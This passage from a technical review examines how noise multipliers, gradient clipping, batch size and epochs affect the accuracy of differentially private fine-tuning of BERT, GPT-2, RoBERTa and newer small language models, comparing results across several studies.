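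F1 understates this collapse. It falls only from 0.891 to 0.675 even though the model has lost all ability to classify, because always answering "positive" scores 0.675. The F1 of 0.71 at σ = 0.3 is only 0.035 higher than that. F1 also depends on which answer the model gets stuck on, since always answering "negative" would score 0. MCC is 0 in both cases. Accuracy also works on a balanced set like this one, provided the reader knows that guessing gets 50.9%. Li, Xu and Dras reported both F1 and MCC, and they stopped at σ = 0.5 because the MCC had reached 0.

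Even the run at σ = 0.01 reached only 88.6%, about five points below the 93.5% that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base on the SST-2 test set. Li, Xu and Dras give no score for a run without clipping or noise, so the cause of this gap cannot be determined from their figures. Clipping is one possible cause. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compared clipping alone to clipping plus noise for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, under four clipping settings. In every setting, the noisy runs had a higher validation loss at each checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The difference was largest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed, so noise slowed learning. The paper does not establish how much of the final gap to ordinary training comes from clipping. The σ = 0.01 run is therefore best treated as the low-noise end of the sweep, not as BERT's normal performance.

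BERT-base may also be easy to disrupt when it is trained for two epochs. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that, with two epochs of training, raising the dropout rate (the share of internal signals that training switches off at random) from 0.1 to 0.4 cut BERT-base's MCC from 0.77 to 0. An MCC of 0 can therefore occur without private training.

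### The missing batch size

Li, Xu and Dras do not state their training batch size. The batch sizes of 1, 2 and 4 in their paper are those used in the attack. If they trained on all 67,349 training sentences and used a standard accountant, their ε values suggest that the training batches were very small too. At σ = 0.5, two epochs in batches of 32 would give an ε of about 3.7 by Rényi accounting, twice the reported 1.87.

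The run at σ = 0.01 also allows a rough estimate of the batch size. With so little noise, sampling batches at random adds almost no privacy, and each step adds about 1/(2σ²) = 5,000 to ε. An ε of 200 million therefore implies about 40,000 steps, or three to four sentences per batch. The estimate is rough because the ε values at σ = 0.1 and 0.3 fit this calculation less well.

The same σ would reduce accuracy much more with small batches, because the noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B for each weight. With batches of 4, σ = 0.5 makes each update as noisy as σ = 16 would with batches of 128.

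### BERT and GPT-2 on three datasets

Faustini and colleagues did use batches of 128. They fine-tuned BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 on SST-2, IMDb and CoLA for 3 to 30 epochs, again with C = 1. For each pair of model and dataset they used seven noise multipliers, which run from 0.014 to 3.06 across the whole study. (Two of their tables disagree about the largest σ for BERT on CoLA, giving 1.91 and 1.191.)

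They also froze most of each model. In BERT they trained the pooler, a small layer that processes the classification token's vector, and the classification matrix that follows it. Together these have 592,130 weights out of about 108 million. In GPT-2 they trained only the final normalisation and scoring layers, which have 3,072 weights out of about 124 million. Freezing layers limits what a model can learn about the task, so accuracy would be lower than with full fine-tuning even without noise. On SST-2 the best accuracies were above 80%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary full fine-tuning.

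Faustini and colleagues report accuracy and MCC only in plots, so the figures here are approximate. On SST-2, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 70% for both models as σ rose from about 0.04 to 1, with some reversals. On IMDb, BERT stayed near 80% at every noise level, while GPT-2's accuracy fell more sharply. On CoLA, both models' MCC was modest and varied erratically with σ.

Faustini and colleagues suggest that noise may have acted on IMDb mainly as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting quirks of its training data. That could explain why BERT's accuracy hardly fell, but it would not show that BERT tolerates noise in general. The learning rate may also be a reason. Faustini and colleagues used 0.003 for BERT on IMDb and 0.00002 on SST-2, a 150-fold difference, and Li, Tramèr and colleagues had found that private training works best with higher learning rates than usual. The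 comparison between the two datasets therefore mixes the effects of the task and the settings.

In the same paper, Faustini and colleagues also trained models on a smaller SST-2 split of 3,100 sentences to test membership attacks, which try to tell whether a sentence was in the training data. BERT's gap between training and test accuracy was −0.22 at all seven noise levels, from σ = 0.042 to σ = 1. Models that had learned different things from differently noised gradients would be unlikely to have gaps that match to two decimals. Models that gave every sentence the same label would all have the same gap, because it would depend only on the share of positive sentences in each split. The most likely explanation is that BERT learned almost nothing in these small runs. The main SST-2 runs don't have this problem, since they had 17 times as many training sentences and reached 80% accuracy.

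Faustini and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Senge, Igamberdiev and Habernal that found the same kind of failure in sentiment analysis, where a low ε pushed models towards predicting a single class. Performance also fell inconsistently across tasks as ε decreased, and sometimes it barely fell at all.

### Sampling error

The SST-2 evaluation set is small enough for luck to matter. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, the standard error of its score on 872 sentences is

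√(0.85 × 0.15 / 872) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. Two models scored on separate samples of this size would need to differ by about 3.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. Models scored on the same sentences need a smaller difference if they agree on most of them.

In the experiment by Li, Xu and Dras, the drop from 88.6% to 85.4% between σ = 0.01 and 0.1 amounts to 28 sentences. If the two models labelled 90 sentences differently, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time. The drop is probably real, but one training run at each σ cannot show how much the score varies with the random seed. The fall of about 25 points between σ = 0.1 and 0.3 is about 15 times the standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it.

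On SST-2, the overall decline of more than ten points that Faustini and colleagues found is also well outside sampling error. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring noise levels are within it, as are most small reversals. The CoLA results are harder to interpret because their test set has only 516 sentences. For a classifier with no skill, the standard error of the MCC is about 1/√516, or 0.044, so two scores can easily differ by 0.1 through chance. Much of the erratic behaviour on CoLA may be due to chance.

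IMDb has 25,000 test reviews, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is only a quarter of a point. A change of several points in BERT's score between noise levels would have to come from training, such as the random noise draws or the starting values of the new weights. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how large this variation is, but the paper gives no spread for these scores.

### Same σ, different ε

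The two studies report very different privacy budgets for BERT on SST-2 at nearly the same σ. Around σ = 0.1, Li, Xu and Dras report ε = 574.55, while Faustini and colleagues report ε = 10,000. Around σ = 0.5, the corresponding figures are 1.87 and 10.

Most of the difference at σ = 0.1 comes from Faustini and colleagues' loose accounting. The best Rényi order gives their run an ε of about 750, so the two runs had similarly poor guarantees. Near σ = 0.5, more of the difference is real. If Li, Xu and Dras did use batches of about 4, each step was about 40 times less likely to include a given sentence than in Faustini and colleagues' run, and at this noise level random sampling hides a sentence's contribution fairly well. Li, Xu and Dras also trained for 2 epochs instead of 4.

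Li, Xu and Dras used a δ of 0.00002, a little above 1/N for SST-2 (about 0.000015). A smaller δ would raise their ε values slightly.

In Li, Xu and Dras's set-up, no tested σ gave both a useful model and a meaningful privacy guarantee. The model still worked at σ = 0.1, but ε was in the hundreds. When ε fell to 9.38, accuracy was about 60%. Li, Tramèr and colleagues did far better on SST-2 at a smaller ε, with a larger model and much larger batches. Li, Xu and Dras's result therefore shows how badly private fine-tuning can go, not how much accuracy must be lost at σ = 0.3.

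### Where the loss becomes serious

Li, Xu and Dras found that most of the accuracy loss occurs between σ = 0.1 and 0.3. Their model lost about three points of accuracy at 0.1 and about three quarters of its advantage over guessing at 0.3. Faustini and colleagues found a more gradual decline on SST-2 and retained some accuracy at σ = 1, although they had less accuracy to lose because they trained so few weights.

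A third sweep showed a steep drop in between. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on SST-2 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The sweep used σ from 0.57 to 0.75, which gave ε from 3.95 down to 1.45. The paper compared two ways of calculating how well an attacker could do against each model. For the same calculated risk, the more exact method allowed a less noisy model whose accuracy was up to 18.3 points higher. Both models come from the same sweep, so accuracy must have varied by at least 18.3 points while σ rose by less than a third.

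Much larger batches move the danger zone upwards. Yang, Mohammady and colleagues (2024), in *LMO-DP*, proposed a different noise distribution and compared it with several existing methods that use Gaussian noise. All runs used batches of 2,048, 6 epochs, C = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. RoBERTa-large, trained on SST-2 with the ghost clipping method of Li, Tramèr and colleagues, gave these results:

| ε | Accuracy |
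|---|---|
| 0.16 | 50.92% |
| 0.3 | 50.92% |
| 0.9 | 89.33% |
| 1.4 | 90.48% |
| 3 | 91.06% |
| no privacy | 96.20% |

The 50.92% score is 444/872, which a model gets by always answering "positive". Other Gaussian methods in the same comparison scored 49.08% (428/872) at ε = 0.16, the score for always answering "negative", so those models had also collapsed to one answer.

Yang and colleagues do not report σ, but it can be estimated roughly with the approximation of Sander and colleagues. Six epochs in batches of 2,048 give a sampling rate of about 0.030 and about 197 steps, so ε = 0.9 needs σ of about 3.3 and ε = 0.3 needs about 10. By this estimate, RoBERTa-large still worked at σ of about 3.3, more than ten times the noise multiplier at which BERT-base had nearly collapsed for Li, Xu and Dras, and it failed somewhere between 3.3 and 10. Yu and colleagues' MNLI run, which also used large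 batches (2,000), lost only 2.4 points at σ = 0.65.

| Study | Model and batch size | Still useful at | Serious loss at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xu and Dras | BERT-base, batch size unstated, probably very small | σ = 0.1 (85%) | σ = 0.3 (about 60%) |
| Faustini and colleagues | BERT and GPT-2, top layers only, 128 | σ ≈ 0.04 (above 80%) | σ ≈ 1 (below 70%) |
| Yang and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 2,048 | σ ≈ 3.3 (89%) | σ ≈ 10 (51%) |

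All three rows are for SST-2, and the σ values in the last row are estimates. A threshold for σ means little without the batch size, because the noise in each averaged gradient depends on both.

Other settings matter as much as the noise multiplier. At ε = 3, all the Gaussian methods that Yang and colleagues ran with the same batch size and number of epochs needed the same σ, but the accuracy of RoBERTa-large ranged from 91.06% with ghost clipping to 51.31% with Yu and colleagues' method. A method that trains only the bias terms (constants added inside each layer) reached 54.58%. Some of the spread in accuracy may come from how well the experimenters tuned each method.

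Yang and colleagues give the Gaussian results for BERT only as plots, but they report the accuracy levels at which they compared training speeds. They chose levels that both their method and the Gaussian baseline could reach. For BERT-base these were 48.51% on MNLI and 70.49% on QQP, compared with 35.5% and 63.2% for always guessing the same label. For BERT-large on QQP the level was 63.18%, no better than that guess, so the comparison measured how quickly a model reached a score that requires no learning. These levels suggest that the Gaussian runs on BERT were weak at strict privacy budgets, but they do not show where the loss began.

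### Newer small models

Recent results for current small models usually give ε without σ. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports classification accuracy for two such models, averaged over three seeds. The first task in the table, AG News, is to sort news stories by topic.

| Model and task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, AG News | 90.1% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
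| LLaMA-3.2-1B, MNLI | 79.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, AG News | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MNLI | 87.2% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 78.9% |

Tightening the budget from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowers accuracy by at most 2.1 points, whereas going from ordinary training to ε = 8 lowers it by 5 to 31. The standard deviations across seeds are below one point, so variation between runs does not explain the larger losses. Accuracy depends far less on the exact amount of noise over this range than it did in the GPT-2 sweep with σ from 0.57 to 0.75, where it fell by at least 18 points as ε went from 3.95 to 1.45. No run used clipping alone, so the effect of noise cannot be separated from that of clipping. The newer models are also much larger than BERT-base, and LLaMA-3.2-1B still lost 31 points on MNLI at ε = 8, four times as many as Gemma-2-2B.

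## Why does so small a noise multiplier do so much harm?

Even a noise multiplier of 0.1 produces a lot of total noise, because DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight separately and BERT-base has 110 million weights. Before averaging, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of only a tenth of the clipping norm C. But C limits the length of the whole gradient, however many weights it covers, so training more weights increases the total noise without increasing the signal.

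### The size of the noise in one update

After division by the batch size B, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σC/B. For p trained weights, the squared length of the noise vector is the sum of p squared draws, which averages p(σC/B)². With thousands or millions of terms this sum hardly varies, so the length of the noise is very close to

σC√p/B

The averaged clipped gradient is the sum of about B vectors, each of length at most C, divided by B, so its length is at most about C. It is usually much shorter because the examples' gradients point in different directions. If 128 clipped gradients of length C pointed in unrelated directions, the length of their average would be only about C/√128, or 0.09C.

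Dividing the noise length by C gives σ√p/B, which equals 1 when σ = B/√p. The table works this out for batches of 128.

| Trained weights (p) | σ | Noise length ÷ C | σ at which the noise is as long as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BERT-base (110 million) | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.012 |
| All of BERT-base (110 million) | 0.5 | 41 | 0.012 |
| BERT's top layers (592,130) | 0.478 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2's top layers (3,072) | 0.458 | 0.20 | 2.3 |

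The last two rows show the runs that Faustini and colleagues reported at ε = 10. In full fine-tuning of BERT-base, the noise at σ = 0.012 is already longer than the longest possible gradient. At σ = 0.5, the noise makes up more than 99.9% of the squared length of the update.

Li, Tramèr and colleagues point out that many researchers blamed this growth with p for the poor results of privately training large models. The signal-to-noise ratio does matter within one set-up. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions, the runs with a higher ratio over the first 30 updates produced better final models.

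Across set-ups, though, the length of the noise is a poor predictor of accuracy. Li, Xu and Dras trained all of BERT-base, and if their batches held about four sentences, the noise at σ = 0.1 was about 260 times C. Their model reached 85% on SST-2. Faustini and colleagues' GPT-2 lost more than ten points on the same task by σ ≈ 1, where the noise was only 0.4 times C. For the same σ and batch size, the noise is also about 1.7 times longer for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base, yet Li and colleagues' large model was more accurate on MNLI at ε = 3 (85.5% against 82.5%).

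### Why a model can still learn

Along any single direction, the noise in each update has a standard deviation of σC/B, however many weights the model has. With σ = 0.5, B = 128 and C = 1, that is 0.004. Suppose the examples agree on one useful direction and push the weights along it by 0.01 per update, 1% of the maximum. Over the 1,680 updates of Faustini and colleagues' BERT run, these pushes add up to 16.8. The random draws of noise partly cancel, so the noise along that direction grows only with the square root of the number of updates and reaches 0.16. The signal there ends up about 100 times larger than the noise, even though the accumulated noise over all directions has a length of about 1,700.

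The noise also moves the weights at random in every other direction. The damage depends on the curvature of the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. If the random movement of each weight has variance v, it raises the expected loss by roughly v/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures over all the weights. That sum can be modest even for 110 million weights if the loss curves strongly in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest.

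Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning is like this. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) found that a few principal components, the directions in which gradients vary most, account for most of the gradients in private fine-tuning of large language models. For convex problems, the paper also gives error bounds that do not grow with the number of weights, under conditions on how large the gradients are in different subspaces. A transformer's loss is not convex, so the theory offers a possible explanation but no guarantee.

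Without such structure, the theoretical guarantees are much weaker. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved a convergence bound for non-convex losses, using a modified clipping rule. The bound contains the factor (1 + σ²p/B²)/T, where σ²p/B² is the square of the noise ratio in the table. At a ratio of 41, a run would need about 1,700 times as many updates as a noiseless one to get the same bound. Real runs do far better. The bound also depends on the starting loss and the curvature, and Bu and colleagues argue that pretraining helps private training by lowering both.

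### What makes learning fail

A higher learning rate speeds up useful movement and random movement together. Suppose the weights must travel a distance D in the useful direction, and the average push in that direction is s per update. Over T updates at learning rate λ they travel λTs, so λ has to be D/(Ts). Over the same updates the noise moves them a random distance of λ√T·σC√p/B. Substituting for λ gives

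random distance / D = (σ√p/B) × (C/s) / √T

Short runs suffer most. For full fine-tuning of BERT-base at σ = 0.5 with batches of 128 and s = 0.1C, the random distance is 20 times the useful one after 420 updates, 10 times after 1,680 and about 3 times after 16,800. (More updates also cost privacy, so a fixed budget would require a larger σ.)

Weak gradients have a similar effect through the factor C/s. In a classifier, the error signal from an example is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a sentence the model already labels correctly with 99% confidence contributes very little. The noise stays the same size throughout training, so the signal falls relative to the noise as the model improves.

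A new output layer makes the early updates less useful. The error signal is multiplied by the layer's randomly initialized matrix before it reaches the pretrained layers, so until training improves that matrix, updates move the pretrained weights in largely arbitrary directions. The new matrix also shares the clipping norm with every other trained weight, because DP-SGD clips the whole gradient at once.

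Li and colleagues' results show how much accuracy a model can lose when it needs a new layer. When they reworded the tasks as filling in a blank, which needs no new layer, RoBERTa-base's accuracy at ε = 3 rose from 86.1% to 91.9% on SST-2 and from 84.6% to 87.4% on QNLI, but barely changed on MNLI or QQP. The new layer may have had time to learn on MNLI and QQP, where training ran for roughly 1,200 updates, compared with only about 200 on SST-2. The fill-in-the-blank wording may also suit sentiment better than comparing two sentences. Choosing words for the blank that fitted the task better added 1 to 2 points in private training but had no significant effect in ordinary training.

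Results on SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs with the same labels as MNLI, are consistent with this. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) fine-tuned pretrained BERT to 74.1% accuracy at ε = 1.25, against 85.4% without privacy. In *DP-AdamBC*, Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023) reset BERT-base's last encoder layer and classifier to random values and got 45 to 48% at ε of about 1. Other settings also differed, so the reset layers may not explain the whole gap between the two papers.

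### Adam when noise dominates

Because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients, a weight with a small but consistent gradient normally moves nearly as far as one with a large gradient. Tang and colleagues showed that DP-Adam loses this property when the noise is large. On average, the noise adds a constant to every weight's squared gradient:

Φ = (σC/B)²

Tang and colleagues measured the effect on SNLI with σ = 0.4, C = 0.1 and B = 256, which gives Φ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. After 10,000 updates, the median running average of the squared gradient was 4 × 10⁻¹³ without noise and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ with it, about 60,000 times larger. The noisy values were nearly the same for all weights, so DP-Adam divided every weight's update by almost the same number and behaved like DP-SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients). When the team ran that optimiser with a matching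 learning-rate schedule, its training loss closely followed DP-Adam's.

In this regime, DP-Adam's steps stay about the same length as σ rises, because dividing by σC/B rescales the noise to a fixed size. The noise therefore moves each weight by about λ√T over the run, whatever σ is. The useful part of each step shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, so the model learns more slowly.

Tang and colleagues tested whether distorting Adam's scaling does harm apart from the random errors that noise adds to gradients. They trained with clipping but no noise, and added a constant to Adam's denominator. Performance fell as the constant grew, so the distorted scaling is harmful even without noise.

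The proposed remedy, DP-AdamBC, subtracts Φ from the running average of squares and sets a floor to avoid dividing by tiny or negative numbers. This causes no extra privacy loss, since Φ depends only on σ, C and B. On SNLI, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 56.1% at ε of about 7 and from 47.5% to 50.1% at about 3. At ε of about 1, the gain was half a point, smaller than the variation between runs, and plain DP-SGD did better than Adam with or without the correction. On QNLI, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.6 points. Correcting the scaling recovers a few points at most, and these models remained far less accurate than ordinary BERT.

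### Clipping bias

Clipping does harm even without noise, because it can change the direction of the average gradient. Suppose a model has one weight and a batch has ten examples, nine with a gradient of +1 and one with a gradient of −20. The true average is −1.1. With a clipping norm of C = 1, the −20 becomes −1 and the average becomes +0.8, so the update moves the weight in the wrong direction.

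More data does not remove this error. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proved that clipping can leave a bias equal to the smaller of V and V²/C², up to constant factors, where V is the variance of the gradients across examples. If every example had the same gradient, V would be 0 and clipping would cause no bias. The same limit applies to DP-SGD. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) tracked the error on two small tabular datasets and found that it grew as the model converged, leaving the model away from the true optimum.

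*Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) describes the usual trade-off in choosing C, in which a smaller C reduces noise but increases bias. A very small C often works well in practice despite the added bias, as *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) noted, although that paper also constructed examples in which clipping prevents convergence.

Li and colleagues got their best results with a clipping norm of C = 0.1, and found that the best norms were small enough to clip almost every gradient throughout training. Using Li and colleagues' settings, Bu and colleagues found that DP-Adam clipped all the gradients in the GPT-2 writing experiments, but on average only about 20 to 60% in classification on QQP, QNLI and MNLI.

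Most of this follows from the noise being proportional to C. If nearly every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves both the signal and the noise, so their ratio stays the same. If most gradients are shorter than C, raising C adds noise without adding signal. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.1 contributes a tenth as much signal as one of length 1, but the noise is the same. Both Macquarie sweeps used C = 1, so their noise was larger than necessary if most gradients were shorter than 1. As C shrinks, the bias also stops growing once C² falls below V, because the smaller of the two terms is then V.

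The optimiser determines how carefully C needs tuning. In DP-SGD, changing a small C has almost the same effect as changing the learning rate by the same factor. Bu and colleagues reproduced an image-recognition experiment in which doubling C cut accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it cut accuracy to 0.1%. In DP-Adam, C multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the update, so it cancels as long as clipping affects nearly all the gradients. This agrees with *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), in which a larger C made little difference to accuracy when fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on MNLI at ε = 8.

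### Automatic clipping

Bu and colleagues' automatic clipping removes C from the list of settings. It replaces each example's gradient g with

g / (‖g‖ + 0.01)

Every gradient then has a length below 1, so the sensitivity is at most 1 and the privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping at the same σ. A gradient's length changes from 1 to 0.99, or from 0.01 to 0.5.

The constant 0.01 deals with what Bu and colleagues call the "lazy region". Suppose 50 positive reviews push one weight by +5 each and 50 negative ones push it by −2 each. If DP-SGD shortens every gradient to length 1, the two groups cancel and the weight doesn't move, although the true average is +1.5. With the constant, the average is about +0.0015, which has the right sign but is a thousandth of the true size. The constant helps more near the end of training, when gradients are short and keep more of their relative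 sizes. Bu and colleagues proved that with the constant, and under a symmetry assumption on the gradients, the true gradient can shrink to zero as training continues, whereas their bound for training without it does not shrink to zero.

They compared it with ordinary clipping on RoBERTa-base at ε = 3, using the settings that Li and colleagues had tuned:

| Clipping rule | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
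|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping, C = 0.1 | 91.86% | 87.42% | 85.56% | 82.45% |
| Automatic clipping | 92.32% | 86.91% | 85.76% | 83.22% |
| No privacy | 94.49% | 91.40% | 87.34% | 85.91% |

The two rules' results differ by less than a point on every task. The main benefit is less tuning. Bu and colleagues estimate that it takes a fifth of the usual search, since only the learning rate remains to be chosen. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) criticises the rule for giving small gradients too much weight. With the constant at 0.01, the rule multiplies a gradient of length 1 by 0.99 and one of length 0.01 by 50, so examples that the model has nearly learned count for more than they would in ordinary training. The paper proposes a weighting that does not always increase as gradients get shorter.

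### Clipping alone, noise alone and both

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI privately at ε = 8. The model had an accuracy of 82.8% and an average gap of 16.6 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 86.4% and 7.0 points without privacy. It was almost fully confident in nearly every answer, right or wrong. When they removed clipping and kept the noise, accuracy rose and calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, improved sharply. Clipping likely causes overconfidence because confidently wrong answers produce the largest gradients, which clipping shortens the most.

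*Inference and Interference* (2023) trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with clipping, noise, both, or neither, using σ = 2.4 and C = 1. Noise alone reached the same final test accuracy as ordinary training. Clipping alone slowed learning after the first few epochs, and clipping with noise was worst. The paper's explanation is that noise pushes the weights off course and larger gradients then pull them back, but clipping prevents those larger gradients.

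These experiments don't show that noise is harmless, because removing clipping also lets the gradients grow far beyond C while the size of the noise is still set by C, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio. A noise-only run also has no privacy guarantee, since nothing limits one example's contribution. In the RoBERTa-base runs on SST-2 described earlier, where both runs used clipping, adding noise raised the validation loss at every checkpoint. Most of the damage in DP-SGD seems to come from combining clipping and noise, because C both caps the signal and sets the size of the noise.

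Clipping can also do harm that accuracy does not measure. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* switched a private BERT run on SNLI to "global clipping" for its last 2,500 updates. This rule preserves the relative lengths of gradients that fall below a bound and discards any gradient above it. The test loss fell from 1.79 to 1.08, while accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.1% for a run that kept ordinary clipping. Zhang and colleagues found that global clipping barely changed accuracy or calibration on RoBERTa, so the benefit may depend on the set-up.

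### Does noise act as a regulariser?

In theory, noise should produce some of the regularisation that Faustini and colleagues suggested for BERT on IMDb. Random movement of the weights raises the loss more where the loss is sharply curved, so noise tends to favour flatter solutions, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) found that noise without clipping steers training towards particular solutions, much as DP-SGD does. But its theoretical analysis lets the noise fade to zero during training, which would make ε grow without limit.

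If noise helped in this way, a model should score higher when trained with some noise than with none. Flat accuracy on IMDb is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the noise did little harm. Zhang and colleagues' results on RoBERTa-base go against the idea. At ε = 8, private training scored below ordinary training on all four text tasks, by 3.6 points on MNLI, 6.4 on QNLI, 3.6 on QQP and 4.0 on SST-2. These runs used clipping as well as noise, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

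Zhang and colleagues also compared private training with ordinary regularisers on MNLI. Stopping after two epochs gave 84.2% accuracy and a calibration gap of 2.9 points, and a dropout rate of 0.3 gave 83.8% and 6.3 points. These strong regularisers lowered accuracy but improved calibration, whereas private training made both worse. On QNLI, the private model had a smaller gap between training and test loss, as a regularised model would, but it was poorly calibrated on both sets, which suggests it had simply learned less.

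The one reported gain from noise is in a 2026 student report by Tao, *Is Privacy Noise Helpful Regularization or Harmful Optimization Noise*. With the smallest training set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% at σ = 0.5 and 77.2% without privacy, averaged over five seeds. The 1.2-point difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The figures are also doubtful. Tao writes that the experiments should be repeated "with measured results", and lists an accuracy of 80.7% for a noise-only run with C = 1,000,000 and σ = 1. By the report's own formula, that run would have added noise with a standard deviation of a million to every weight's summed gradient, which would have made any model useless.

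## How should batch size and epochs be traded against noise?

The noise in the averaged gradient is proportional to σ/B, so a larger batch reduces it just as a smaller σ does. At a given ε, increasing the batch size is usually the better option, as long as the run still has enough updates to learn the task. Published advice can seem contradictory, mostly because experiments hold different things constant as the batch grows.

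| Held constant | What grows | Noise per update (σ/B) | ε | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ and epochs | B | falls as 1/B | rises | same | improves until updates run short |
| σ and B | E | same | rises | grows with E | usually improves |
| ε and epochs | B | falls | same | same | improves until updates run short |
| ε and updates | B, and E with it | falls, then levels off | same | grows with B | improves, then levels off |
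| σ/B and updates | B and σ, and E with them | same | falls steeply while σ is below about 2 | grows with B | about the same, sometimes worse |

Compute here means the number of examples the run processes, E × N. A large batch doesn't need more memory, because a program can process it in small pieces, add up the clipped gradients, and then update the weights once.

### The effective noise multiplier

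Li and colleagues call σ/q the effective noise multiplier. Since q = B/N, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight can be written as

σC/B = (C/N) × (σ/q)

For a given dataset and clipping norm, the noise in one update depends on σ/q, not on σ alone. Raising B puts each example in more updates, so keeping the same ε requires a larger σ. But q also grows in proportion to B, so a larger batch reduces the noise in each update if σ grows more slowly than B.

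Li and colleagues also used this quantity to transfer settings between datasets. They tuned on one text-generation task and, for the larger classification tasks, kept the sampling rate of their SST-2 runs instead of the batch size, so a batch of 1,024 on SST-2 corresponds to about 6,000 on MNLI.

### Four ways to spend ε = 3 on SST-2

The table below gives four plans for the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2, all with ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. The σ values come from the Rényi formulas above with the tighter conversion. The last two columns give the length of the noise vector when training all 110 million weights of BERT-base, and the total signal-to-noise ratio η.

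| B | Epochs | Updates (T) | σ | σ/q | Noise length ÷ C | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 1,579 | 0.62 | 328 | 51 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 197 | 0.82 | 54 | 8.4 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 1,579 | 1.17 | 77 | 12 | 0.37 |
| 67,349 (all) | 1,579 | 1,579 | 59 | 59 | 9.2 | 0.47 |

With three epochs, the larger batch needs a σ about a third higher, but its updates are a sixth as noisy and training takes no extra compute. The larger batch allows only 197 updates, though, which may be too few to train a new classification layer. Li and colleagues used a similar plan on SST-2, training for three epochs with a batch size chosen from 512 and 1,024.

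Running the larger batch for 24 epochs brings the number of updates back to 1,579 but takes eight times the compute. Each update still has less than a quarter of the noise it has with B = 128.

The plans differ in their number of updates, so η, which covers the whole run, is the fairer comparison. At this budget, full-batch training gives η = 0.47 regardless of the number of updates, and no plan with random batches can exceed that under the same accountant. The plan with B = 128 reaches less than a fifth of that value. All four plans have the same formal guarantee, so the small batch gives up most of the signal that ε = 3 allows.

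### Raising B or E at a fixed σ

Suppose a run uses B = 128 and σ = 0.62 for three epochs. Raising B to 1,024 at the same σ cuts the noise per update by a factor of eight and raises ε from 3 to about 6.5. Training for 24 epochs instead leaves the noise per update unchanged and raises ε to about 4.8. Either change multiplies η by √8, or about 2.8.

When σ is large, increasing the batch size or the number of epochs by the same factor raises ε equally, because ε depends on B and E only through their product. At σ = 0.62, adding epochs raises ε less than enlarging the batch, since a low sampling rate still hides an example fairly well, but the extra epochs take eight times the compute. At σ = 0.1, neither option is attractive because ε is already in the hundreds.

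At a fixed ε, training for more epochs also requires only a modest increase in σ while σ is small. With a batch size of 1,024, σ rises from 0.82 for 3 epochs to 1.17 for 24, an increase of 43%, so η doubles in the table. Above σ of about 2, σ grows roughly as √T, so eight times as many updates would require a σ 2.8 times as large. η then stops improving, because additional epochs give the model more updates but no more signal relative to the noise.

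### Fixed ε and fixed epochs

Someone with a fixed compute budget faces this trade-off. Li and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning GPT-2 on E2E, a dataset of more than 40,000 restaurant descriptions, at ε = 3. They varied the batch size and learning rate and scored the output with BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written references on a scale of 0 to 100.

The best private models scored about 62, compared with 69.5 for a model that the same team fine-tuned without privacy. They needed both a large batch and a high learning rate. A small batch with a low learning rate, which is common in ordinary fine-tuning, did considerably worse, so people who keep their usual settings lose more accuracy than the noise alone would cause.

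A high learning rate is used with a large batch because there are fewer updates, so each must change the weights more. Li and colleagues used a default of 0.001 in these experiments, whereas Devlin and colleagues recommended 0.00002 to 0.00005 for ordinary BERT fine-tuning.

A batch can also be too large for a fixed number of epochs. Sander and colleagues ran a related test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where they held η and σ constant. In that case doubling the batch allows only a quarter as many updates, which halves the compute. They simulated several schedules at small scale and compared them with one of 72,000 updates:

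| Updates | Batch size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 288,000 | 128 | −1.9 points |
| 72,000 | 256 | baseline |
| 18,000 | 512 | +1.3 points |
| 9,000 | 756 | −6.2 points |

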